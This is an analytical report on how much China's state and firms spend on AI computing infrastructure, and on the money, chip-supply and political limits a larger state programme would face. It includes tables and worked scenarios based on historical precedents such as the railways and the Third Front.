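A count of projects inside China gives a similar figure, but it probably includes a lot of money that nobody has spent yet. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) reports 728.8 billion yuan of investment in AI computing infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2026, or about 970 billion at an annual rate. Only 13.6% of the projects were operating, and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation.

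### The computing network and the "Six Networks"

The state's plans centre on a national computing network that would link data centres across the country, so that customers could send work to wherever there is spare capacity. A firm in Shanghai could run its models in Inner Mongolia, where wind and solar power costs around 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The plan has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

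In April 2026 the leadership made this network part of a larger programme called the Six Networks, which also covers water, power grids, telecoms, logistics and underground pipes. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) quotes an estimate by the brokerage China Securities that the programme will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030. *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (Zhao, 2026) gives 25 trillion yuan, or about 3.6% of GDP a year.

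China would have spent most of this anyway. China Securities expects the total to be nearly 50% higher than investment in the same six sectors between 2021 and 2025. The increase is therefore about 1.7 trillion yuan a year, or 1.2% of GDP, and a large part of it will pay for pipes, power lines and flood defences.

The computing part is 4 trillion yuan. On 31 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it expected this much new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes the commission's spokesperson as saying that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. Spread evenly, this is 800 billion yuan a year, or 0.57% of 2025 GDP. It is closer to 0.5% of the larger GDP expected in the later 2020s.

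The 4 trillion yuan is less than firms already intend to spend. Rhodium's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to 2.2 trillion yuan, more than half of the five-year total. The remaining 1.8 trillion would allow only about 590 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, less than half of the 2027 level. The agency may have used a narrower definition, or it may have been cautious, as Chinese railway planners were for years. Either way, its figure looks like a forecast of company spending, with little added by the state.

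### The draft plan for 2 trillion yuan

A plan that Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026 would involve far more public money. Government agencies were drafting a programme to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with state telecom firms running most of them. That is 400 billion yuan a year, or 0.29% of 2025 GDP. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* says most of the money would come from government debt, including ultra-long special bonds, which the central government repays over several decades. *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões* (Pires, 2026) says bank loans and private capital would only supplement that debt. The draft would also bring forward the target date for a working national network from 2030 to 2028.

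Official statements since then have given companies the leading role. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson for the planning agency said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, and that the agency would coordinate and give guidance (China Daily, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). The July announcement also emphasized investment by companies. On 19 August the agency set up a body to coordinate grid operators, telecom firms and computing suppliers, and a week later it was still working out how to finance the six networks. In October the central authorities included the computing network in new guidelines for the economy (Xinhua, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, 2026).

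None of these announcements confirms the 2 trillion yuan or the use of special bonds. Beijing may have dropped the bond financing, or it may have kept it and preferred to talk about private investment, which it wants to encourage. The August meetings covered fiscal support as well as prices and finance, so public money was still under discussion. For now, the draft is best treated as a sign of how much Beijing was willing to consider, and the 2 trillion yuan as promised money at most.

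### Why the figures must not be added

The annual figures overlap, so adding them would count much of the money two or three times. They are 932 billion yuan from Rhodium's firms, 800 billion from the July announcement and 400 billion from the draft plan, which add up to 1.5% of GDP. If China Mobile used 10 billion yuan from a special bond to equip a data centre, for example, all three figures would include the purchase. The draft plan would count it because the state paid for it and a telecom firm runs the centre. The July figure would include it as new direct investment in the computing network, and Rhodium's would include it as part of China Mobile's capital spending.

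| Figure | Total (billion yuan) | Period | Per year (billion yuan) | Share of 2025 GDP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' AI capital spending (Rhodium Group) | 932 | 2026 | 932 | 0.66% | Forecast from company plans |
| New direct investment in computing networks | 4,000 | 2026–30 | 800 | 0.57% | Official expectation |
| Draft data-centre plan | 2,000 | five years | 400 | 0.29% | Unconfirmed |
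| All six networks | 25,000 | 2026–30 | 5,000 | 3.6% | Projection, mostly for other sectors |

The figure for firms is the best baseline because it covers a single year and comes closest to actual spending. The draft plan is still useful because it indicates how much the state itself might pay.

### Who pays

**Internet companies** pay the most. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan over three years. It spent 126 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, up from 86 billion a year earlier, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Internet companies have funded their spending with profits from shopping, games and advertising, and with share sales and bank loans, whereas American firms have turned to bonds. Some of the Chinese companies' spending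 therefore depends on credit from state banks.

**State telecom companies** own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, by Everlyn and colleagues' count. Wu reports that at least 158 data-centre projects awarded contracts of more than 100 million yuan each through public tenders in the first seven months of 2026. These contracts were worth over 113 billion yuan in total, and the telecom companies accounted for more than half. If that means half by value, they were awarding large contracts at a rate of about 100 billion yuan a year. Smaller purchases could raise their spending to perhaps 200 billion yuan a year. The state controls these companies and can tell them to build, but their money comes largely from phone and internet customers.

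**Central and local budgets** pay for subsidies and some public computing centres, but neither level of government publishes a total for AI compute. Special bonds would make the central government's contribution much larger if Beijing approved the draft plan.

Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that China's **guidance funds** had attracted promises of 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, and that nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. If investors had paid in all of the promised money and the funds had spent it over ten years, AI-related firms would have received at most 190 billion yuan a year, or 0.14% of GDP. The true amount is lower because investors have not paid in everything they promised. "AI-related" also covers chipmakers and robot builders, which spend most of what they receive on things other than AI compute.

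**The national AI fund**, which two ministries set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan. Spread over five years, that would be 12 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of GDP. Part of the money comes from the third phase of the Big Fund, according to South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), so adding the AI fund's 60 billion to the Big Fund's 344 billion would count that part twice. A separate national venture fund has 100 billion yuan to spread across AI, quantum technology, drugs and other industries.

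The state matters much more to young AI companies than to data centres. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture funds, partly because foreign investors had left. A start-up that raises a few hundred million yuan from such a fund may owe its existence to the state, but that amount is small compared with the national total, which ByteDance and Alibaba dominate.

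### Estimating the state's part

No source divides China's AI spending between the state and private firms, so this estimate of the state's share adds up the figures above. State telecom firms probably spend 100 billion to 200 billion yuan a year. Budgets and state funds might put another 20 billion to 100 billion into AI computing. The low end of that range is roughly what the two new national funds spend each year, and the high end assumes that about half of the maximum for guidance funds goes to AI compute. The state's total would then be 120 billion to 300 billion yuan a year, which is 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP and between an eighth and a third of Rhodium's total.

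Without the telecom firms, the state's part would be less than 0.1% of GDP, about the same as the chip funds at their peak. The firms count toward the spending Beijing directs, because their managers answer to the state, but they add to the burden on taxpayers only if the government has to cover their losses.

If the draft plan were approved and its 400 billion yuan a year replaced what the telecom firms now spend on their own account, the state's part would be a little over 0.3% of GDP. If all of it were added to present spending, the state's part could reach 0.5%. Replacement seems more likely, because the same telecom firms would run the new centres, and they have limited staff and access to chips.

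This estimate leaves out electricity, where the state spends far more. Everlyn and colleagues report that the national grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. That is about 0.7% of GDP a year, more than all the AI capital spending in Rhodium's forecast. The grid serves every factory and household, so only a small part of this spending counts as a cost of AI. But a data centre in Inner Mongolia depends on power lines that its owner did not pay for, so company accounts slightly understate how much AI depends on the state.

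### What Beijing says it wants

Official documents are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI+" programme aims to bring it into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, communications and public administration, according to BOFIT, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes robots and drones that use AI. The October guidelines list the computing network among the ways to combine digital technology with the rest of the economy. Xinhua adds that the network should make AI cheaper for small firms. The Six Networks also serve an older purpose, supporting demand while the economy slows.

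Self-reliance is the other consistent aim. The draft data-centre plan would require at least 80% Chinese technology, leaving little room for Nvidia and AMD (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The rule would guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, but the state could end up buying slower chips than private firms would choose, so its spending might buy less computing per yuan than ByteDance's.

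### Is there a drive for the most capable models?

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a global leader in AI by 2030 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But a country could lead the world in AI-equipped factories without having the best model, so where the money and chips go is better evidence of China's priorities than the plan's stated goal.

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that Beijing puts wide use of AI first. Training a very large model is easiest with tens of thousands of chips working closely together in one place, but much of the new public capacity is scattered. The centre in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, handles work for tourism, local government and satellite data, and Wu notes that smaller centres have opened in counties in Xinjiang and Yunnan. The telecom firms that would run most of the centres in the draft plan are not among the leading model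 developers. The national AI fund looks for young companies, especially in robots and self-driving vehicles. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state investment drive would favour chips over the leading AI laboratories.

DeepSeek's situation also supports this conclusion. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has said the company cannot afford to train the largest models. A government determined to have the world's most capable model would presumably have provided the money, since even a few tens of billions of yuan would be a tiny share of GDP.

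Some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that officials were preparing to borrow for data centres while government debt was forcing cuts elsewhere, which suggests that AI ranks above many other uses of public money. A researcher at the planning agency's information centre lists training large models first among the uses of the computing network. Some of the ten national clusters could be large enough for this, and chips that serve factories by day could in principle train models at other times. State investors have also shown interest in DeepSeek. In May 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported that the third phase of the Big Fund had been invited to join DeepSeek's financing, and in June The Wire China (2026) reported that the national AI fund was finalising talks to invest.

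The behaviour of Chinese developers is harder to interpret. They have concentrated on efficient models and large numbers of users, and their best models trail the American leaders by about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison that BOFIT cites. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their choices to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. While computing remains scarce, the firms' behaviour looks the same whichever is the main reason. If the main reason is a shortage of chips and money, developers might turn to much larger models as soon as they could get more of either, but if it is policy, they would use extra computing mostly to serve customers.

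An investment in DeepSeek would be the clearest sign yet that the state wants to back a leading laboratory directly, but the amount would matter more than the signal. Even if the national AI fund put all of its 60 billion yuan into the company, that would be only about an eighth of what ByteDance may spend in 2026.

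## What would limit a larger programme: money, chips and politics

China could probably borrow enough to spend an extra 1% of its GDP a year on AI compute, but in 2026 it would have struggled to find the chips. One percent of GDP is 1.4 trillion yuan ($209 billion), about one and a half times what Chinese firms already plan to spend this year. It serves here as a test case, not a forecast. A forecaster can put any proposed share through the same four checks:

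1. Work out who would supply the money, and what that would do to budgets and debt.
2. Compare the sum with the cost of all the chips that China could make or import.
3. Reduce the result for equipment that would stand idle.
4. Ask what the leadership would have to cut, and what might persuade it to do so.

### What China already spends on industrial policy

Estimates of what China spends on supporting its industries range from 1.7% to 4.9% of GDP. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the total was at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019. It omitted everything that could not be measured and used cautious assumptions for the rest. That minimum was more than China's military spending, and more than twice the share in South Korea, the next highest of the eight economies compared. Kennedy later used less cautious assumptions and got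 4.9%, according to The Wire China.

*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that the country's industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year. The paper values cheap loans and land at market prices, using company accounts and the land registry, and assumes that unlisted firms get support at the same rate as listed ones.

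*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND report by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), points out that this last assumption may be wrong. It cites research showing that listed firms received 30% to 50% of all subsidies to industrial firms between 2007 and 2013, but listed manufacturers earned only about a quarter of manufacturing revenue in 2023. If both figures held in the same year, scaling up listed firms' subsidies by revenue would overstate total subsidies by 20% to 100%.

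| Source | Year | Share of GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPippo and colleagues (CSIS) | 2019 | at least 1.73% | Subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and land, state research money, state investment funds, some support specific to state firms |
| Kennedy's revision, in The Wire China | 2019 | 4.9% | The CSIS calculation with wider assumptions |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues (IMF) | 2023 | about 4% | Cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, cheap land |
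| DiPippo and colleagues (RAND) | 2025 | 0.13% | Only the cash subsidies that listed firms report |
| Boullenois and colleagues (Rhodium) | 2026 | 0.9% | Only the national science and technology budget |

The RAND and Rhodium figures each cover only one part of the total, so they are consistent with the larger figures. If China spends 2% to 4% of GDP on all its favoured industries, an extra 1% of GDP for AI compute would raise that spending by a quarter to a half.

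However, these estimates measure what support costs the state, which can be far less than the money it directs. If a state bank lends 100 billion yuan at 3% when the market rate would be 5%, the estimates include only the 2 billion yuan a year that the borrower saves in interest. Lending firms 1.4 trillion yuan for data centres on those terms would add 28 billion yuan a year, or 0.02% of GDP, to measured industrial policy, provided that the firms repaid the loans.

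### Tight local budgets and central borrowing room

Local governments paid for much of China's past industrial policy, and many are now short of money. In 2020 Beijing restricted borrowing by property developers. Developers then bought less land, which reduced one of local governments' main sources of income. Beijing also caps local bond sales and has tightened control of the companies through which local governments borrow off their books. Provinces could still give land to a data-centre programme, as they did for the railways, but most could add little cash.

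Total government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, according to Boullenois and colleagues, who compare it with an average of around 34% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Part of that gap is probably due to different definitions, because the OECD average includes social security contributions. The deficit is a clearer sign of strain. RAND puts the combined budget deficit at 9% of GDP in 2025, and the IMF's wider measure, which includes off-budget borrowing, was 14.3%.

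China's total debt is also high. In *Why China's debt keeps climbing while others' have eased*, the brokerage economist Li Xunlei reports that the combined debt of households, firms and government passed 300% of GDP in mid-2025. On a slightly different measure, the ratio rose by 47 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while America's fell by 7 points.

Most of this debt belongs to firms, households and local governments. The central government owed only 26.4% of GDP in early 2025. If it borrowed an extra 1% of GDP every year for five years, and nominal GDP grew by 4% a year, the new debt would reach about 4.6% of GDP, before interest. At an assumed rate of 2%, interest on it would cost less than 0.1% of GDP a year. Beijing might also have to rescue some local governments, so not all of its capacity to borrow is available for AI. Even so, the debt ratio alone would not stop a five-year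 programme of this size.

The government can also draw on state-owned banks, which hold much of Chinese households' large savings and will lend in a slump when private banks would hold back. In March 2026 some large banks were aiming to increase loans to technology firms by around 30%, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan. But the banks are weaker than they were during the railway boom. Their assets grew by 18% a year from 2007 to 2016 and by only about 9% a year from 2017 to 2024, and their profits worsened in 2025 even though the big ones received 520 billion yuan of new capital.

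Borrowed money also earns less than it used to. Li puts the return on China's capital at 7.7% in 2019, down from a peak above 20%. This is an argument against another building boom, but a supporter of AI spending could also use it to argue for shifting investment towards AI. Information technology makes up only about 10% of Chinese investment, compared with more than half in the United States, and Li wants money moved out of wasteful infrastructure into technology and education.

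### The cash flow of the firms that pay now

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu no longer earn enough to cover their investment. Their combined free cash flow, the cash from their operations minus capital spending, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Their capital spending in those six months was 208 billion yuan, so their operations must have brought in about 192 billion. If they doubled that spending, they would have to raise more than 200 billion yuan from outsiders every six months.

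The large cloud companies' income depends heavily on Chinese shoppers, who are spending cautiously. The Chinese business site Huxiu, summarising Rhodium's full report, says that 57% of their revenue in 2025 was tied to domestic consumption. Profit at Alibaba's shopping business fell by 44% in its latest financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

All of China's AI models together earn only about $10.7 billion (72 billion yuan) a year, less than 8% of this year's capital spending. OpenAI earns $40 billion and Anthropic $65 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out indirect gains, such as the better-targeted advertising that helped raise Tencent's marketing revenue by 22% in the second quarter. Even so, most of the money for a bigger build-out would have to come from lenders and shareholders.

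Chinese technology companies have so far been able to borrow large sums at low interest rates. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September, and Tencent pays around 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans, compared with 4.4% on the bonds of the big American cloud companies. Funding from shareholders is less dependable. Four leading AI developers, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised 9 billion yuan from investors in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, has fallen by 43% since late July, Stan reports, so the developers may find it hard to raise as much again.

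### Does money or chips matter more?

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, thinks that financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. His argument is strongest if Chinese chip factories expand as planned, because firms could then buy far more computing than their customers pay for and would depend on share prices and bank loans to cover the difference.

Low revenue would be a problem for the state as well. If AI equipment bought for 1.4 trillion yuan lasted five years, it would lose 280 billion yuan of value each year, almost four times the current annual revenue from all Chinese AI models.

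Recent experience, however, suggests that chips are the tighter limit. Rhodium Group itself reports that Tencent's capital spending fell gradually in 2025 because the company could not get enough AI chips. Spending across the industry rose sharply in 2026, when SMIC supplied more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be getting easier. If money had been the tighter limit, extra chips would have raised spending much less.

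AI should also account for only about 1.5% to 2% of China's investment even in 2027, so banks could finance much more of it by lending a little less to other borrowers. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, argues that China's way of financing AI may survive a downturn better than America's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projects that China's chip shortage will get worse as demand for computing grows.

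The disagreement is partly about who pays. Wright is probably right about firms that have to satisfy investors, but in a national AI effort the state would supply or guarantee the money, as it did when it restored the railway ministry's credit in 2011. The chip shortage would then be the tighter limit for the next few years, and money would matter more the longer the programme ran.

### Where more money would only raise prices

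Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they will have as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship this year.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest AI data centres, yet Epoch estimated in November that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and its cost at $6.4 billion. At that size and cost, Huawei's entire AI chip output for 2026 would fill about eleven such sites, for roughly $70 billion, or 0.33% of China's GDP. This estimate is rough, because Horinger uses older Huawei chips and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. But firms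 already want the chips, so a state programme that spent an extra 1% of GDP would mostly be bidding against them.

Suppose buyers have $30 billion to spend on 1.5 million chips, so the price is $20,000 each. If the state adds another $30 billion and the number of chips stays the same, the price can rise to $40,000 without adding any computing power. Huawei and its suppliers can use the extra profits to build factories, but the added output would come years later.

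The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei this year, but that ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A programme that spent most of its money in 2028 or later would therefore get more for it than one that spent heavily now.

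Chinese chips also give less computing for the money. By Epoch's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. If a programme spent 80% of its chip budget on Huawei's chips, in line with Beijing's draft rule on Chinese technology, and 20% on Nvidia's, it would get about 44% of the computing it would get by buying only Nvidia's. For tasks limited by memory speed, the two chips give about the same value.

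Imports could relieve the shortage, but the US government decides how many chips China can legally import. Smuggling has been substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, nearly nine times Horinger's computing load. In November 2026 the United States restricted the renting of American chips in overseas data centres, a practice Chinese developers had used to get around the export controls.

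Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing the United States will have than Chinese firms can use at home and abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
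| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Chinese money can influence only the growth of domestic chip output. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant writing in DigiChina, thinks the state can do little more to speed up that growth. She sees making advanced chips as an engineering problem now.

Power is much less of a constraint than chips. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 51. With more money, China could quickly build more power lines and data-centre halls, but the halls would be useless without chips.

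### Idle data centres and copied projects

Many local governments have built data centres to meet official targets rather than demand. Schaefer writes that they often ignored whether the local grid could supply the power or whether anyone nearby needed the computing. The resulting small, scattered sites compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies would.

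A Chinese state-backed institute puts the country's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer attributes the difference to state firms and agencies that run their own servers. The rate therefore seems to measure how widely organisations use shared cloud services, and it doesn't mean that 72% of China's AI chips are idle.

Xi Jinping complained in July 2025 that provinces were duplicating one another's projects. He said officials proposing projects always named AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which in practice means more central control over where it is built. The same month, the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer.

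Leasing makes the risk harder to see. More than half of the new computing centres in the first half of 2026 used lease finance, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays rent. One Sichuan company sold its AI chips to leasing companies, rented them back and used the cash to buy more. It went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies lost money as a result in the second quarter, according to Huxiu. Nobody can be sure what used AI chips will sell for in two or three years, so a lender that takes them as security may recover little.

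Copying other cities' policies also hurts the firms it is meant to help. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that firms in cities that do this end up with lower revenue, profits and productivity. Solar power is an extreme case. Rhodium's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* explains that local governments gave solar manufacturers grants on condition that they built a certain amount of capacity by a deadline. By February 2024, solar module makers were using only 23% of their capacity.

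If 30% of an AI programme's computing capacity sat idle in the same way, spending 1% of GDP would provide as much useful computing as spending 0.7% with no idle capacity.

Central planning could reduce this waste, because the national computing network should help put idle machines to use and Beijing can still cheaply cancel the many projects that exist only on paper. But a sudden order to spend far more would tend to increase it, because officials would again have to show results quickly, and that is easier to do by building new data centres than by getting them used.

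### What Beijing would have to cut

The government plans to keep its deficit roughly steady as a share of GDP. If it did so and paid for the whole test programme from the budget, it would have to cut other spending by an amount equal to about 6.5% of its revenue, which is more than the entire science and technology budget.

The obvious spending cuts would all be difficult. The government set aside 300 billion yuan in 2025 to help people replace old cars and appliances. Ending that scheme would cover about a fifth of the cost, but it would hurt consumer spending, which provides much of the income that Alibaba and its rivals invest in AI. The large grants to carmakers, airlines and steelmakers would also be hard to cut, because many of these companies have weak profits and a lot of employees.

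The Chinese government also seldom withdraws support from a company. High-speed rail is no longer a top priority, yet CRRC, which builds the trains, still receives the seventh-largest direct subsidies of any listed firm, according to Boullenois and colleagues. The list of priorities has grown to cover almost every industry. The new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, but it presents AI largely as a way to improve other industries. A programme that took money from those industries would contradict that aim.

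Beijing could avoid visible cuts by passing the cost to others. RAND's report describes a general move from subsidies to mandates, in which the state tells banks, state firms and public bodies what to finance or buy. If the state ordered its telecom firms to build data centres, the spending would barely show in the budget, but the firms' customers might face higher prices or worse service.

### What kind of shock might change this

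Fear of attack led China to start the Third Front, and the global financial crisis led to the stimulus of 2008. Government debt rose by 7.3 percentage points of GDP in 2009 alone. But debt also rose by about 13 points between the end of 2015 and the end of 2017, when there was no global crisis, so Beijing does not always need an emergency to borrow heavily.

An economic slump in China could lead to more spending on AI, but probably not to a huge programme. AI is too small a part of investment to make up for the fall in property and infrastructure building, and spending on imported chips supports few Chinese jobs. Most stimulus money would probably go to construction and power lines, which builders can start at once.

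A security shock could have a much larger effect. The American debate over export controls now centres on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Some in Washington believe that whoever develops it first will gain a decisive lead. If China's leaders came to believe this too, they would see AI less as industrial policy and more as a matter of national security, as Mao saw the atomic bomb. So far, Rhodium Group expects Beijing to continue pursuing self-reliance.

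The shock that prompted such a programme would probably also make chips harder to get. If both governments believed that a decisive lead was within reach, Washington would have strong reason to enforce its strictest controls, which Rhodium estimates would widen the computing gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Beijing might then be willing to spend several times as much as it does now, but for the first few years much of the money would have to go into chip and memory factories instead of working data centres.

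## Turning the precedents into an estimate: a worked example

If China spent the same share of GDP on AI compute as it spent on all railways in 2010, it would spend about 2.9 trillion yuan ($439 billion) a year. That is three times what Chinese firms plan to spend in 2026, but a little over half of what American firms are spending. Until about 2030, much of the extra money would buy few extra chips.

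### From shares of GDP to yearly spending

The calculation multiplies China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan by a precedent's share, then subtracts the 932 billion yuan that firms already plan to spend this year. For the railways it runs:

Total = 140.19 trillion × 2.1% = 2.94 trillion yuan

Additional spending = 2.94 trillion − 0.93 trillion = 2.01 trillion yuan

The table does the same for the other precedents. Its last column compares each total with the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium expects the United States to invest in data centres in 2026.

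| Precedent | Share of GDP | Total per year (yuan) | Total per year (dollars) | Additional to 2026 plans (yuan) | Compared with US spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip funds, average | 0.05% | 70 billion | $10 billion | – | 1% |
| High-speed rail, average | 0.4–0.65% | 560–910 billion | $84–136 billion | – | 10–17% |
| Nuclear programme, average | 0.9% | 1.26 trillion | $188 billion | 0.33 trillion | 24% |
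| High-speed rail, peak | 1–1.5% | 1.4–2.1 trillion | $209–314 billion | 0.5–1.2 trillion | 26–39% |
| Nuclear, missiles and satellite, average | 1–2% | 1.4–2.8 trillion | $209–418 billion | 0.5–1.9 trillion | 26–52% |
| All railways, 2010 | 2.1% | 2.94 trillion | $439 billion | 2.01 trillion | 55% |
| Third Front, average | 4.8% | 6.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 126% |
| Third Front, peak | 7% | 9.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 8.9 trillion | 183% |

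A dash marks a total smaller than what firms already spend, though such a programme could still add to that spending. The chip funds' share counts only the funds' own money, so a compute fund of the same size could add as much as 70 billion yuan, or about 7%, to company spending. The railway share covers everyone's investment in railways, so company spending on AI has to be subtracted from the total it implies.

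To match $800 billion, China would have to spend 5.36 trillion yuan, or 3.8% of its GDP. That share is well above the railway peak but below the Third Front's average. The Carnegie Endowment, using a narrower count, puts this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, which equals 3.2% of China's GDP.

Matching American computing power would cost China more than matching American spending. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At that premium, China would need to spend 6.1% of GDP, close to the Third Front's peak, and would also need someone to sell it the chips.

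The American figure will also change. If it grew by a fifth in 2027, the matching share would rise to 4.2%. The figure could also fall, because American firms are running short of cash. Rhodium Group reports that the free cash flow of the five largest spenders dropped from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

### How quickly spending could rise

Two of the precedents are of little use here because spending on them rose more slowly than Chinese firms' AI spending already has. Spending on the nuclear programme took nine years to reach 1.1% of GDP, and spending through the chip funds barely grew as a share of GDP in a decade.

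The slow path follows the railways, where investment rose by 0.7% of GDP in the two years after 2008. That is 0.35 percentage points a year, almost exactly as much as AI spending rose between 2025 and 2026. The fast path follows the Third Front. Within about two years of Mao's decision, the interior was receiving 2% to 3% of GDP more than it otherwise would have, an increase of roughly 1.25 points a year.

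Both paths in the table start from a decision at the beginning of 2027. The table assumes that GDP in current prices grows by 4% a year. The fast path stops rising at 4.8% of GDP, the Third Front's average. The current-plans column uses Rhodium's forecast for 2027 and keeps spending at the same share of GDP after that.

| Year | Current plans | Slow path (railway pace) | Fast path (Third Front pace) |
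|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.64% ($139 billion) | 0.64% ($139 billion) | 0.64% ($139 billion) |
| 2027 | 0.85% ($193 billion) | 0.99% ($224 billion) | 1.89% ($428 billion) |
| 2028 | 0.85% ($200 billion) | 1.34% ($315 billion) | 3.14% ($739 billion) |
| 2029 | 0.85% ($208 billion) | 1.69% ($414 billion) | 4.39% ($1,075 billion) |
| 2030 | 0.85% ($216 billion) | 2.04% ($519 billion) | 4.80% ($1,222 billion) |

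Even at the railway pace, AI compute spending would not reach the railways' peak share until 2030. China may not be able to sustain that share for long. Railway investment stayed at its peak for only two years, and the Third Front's sixteen years at nearly 5% relied on a state budget that paid for almost everything.

### Would chips or money run out first?

Calculating the chip limit takes three steps: estimating how much computing power Chinese factories can produce, what it costs, and therefore how much China could spend on it.

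Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets roughly two-thirds of that memory, so all Chinese designers might produce 1.5 million. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China starts production on 18 times as many memory wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch considers only a tenfold increase reasonable for CXMT, the main supplier. Scaling the optimistic case down to a tenfold increase and adding the other designers gives 10 million to 15 million for the whole country.

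Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of an H100. Epoch assumes the chip costs $20,000, so an H100-equivalent costs $40,000. If chips are two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, the full cost per H100-equivalent is $60,000. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, as Berg and Ho assumed for American buyers, that falls to about $36,000 in 2028 and $21,000 in 2030.

Multiplying the two suggests that data centres filled with Chinese chips could absorb about $53 billion in 2028 and $210 billion to $315 billion in 2030. Epoch's optimistic case would raise the 2030 figure to $380 billion to $570 billion. The price is the least certain input. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, or only $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips. Many of those are older or simpler models, but if Chinese chips are that cheap, the data centres would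 absorb even less money.

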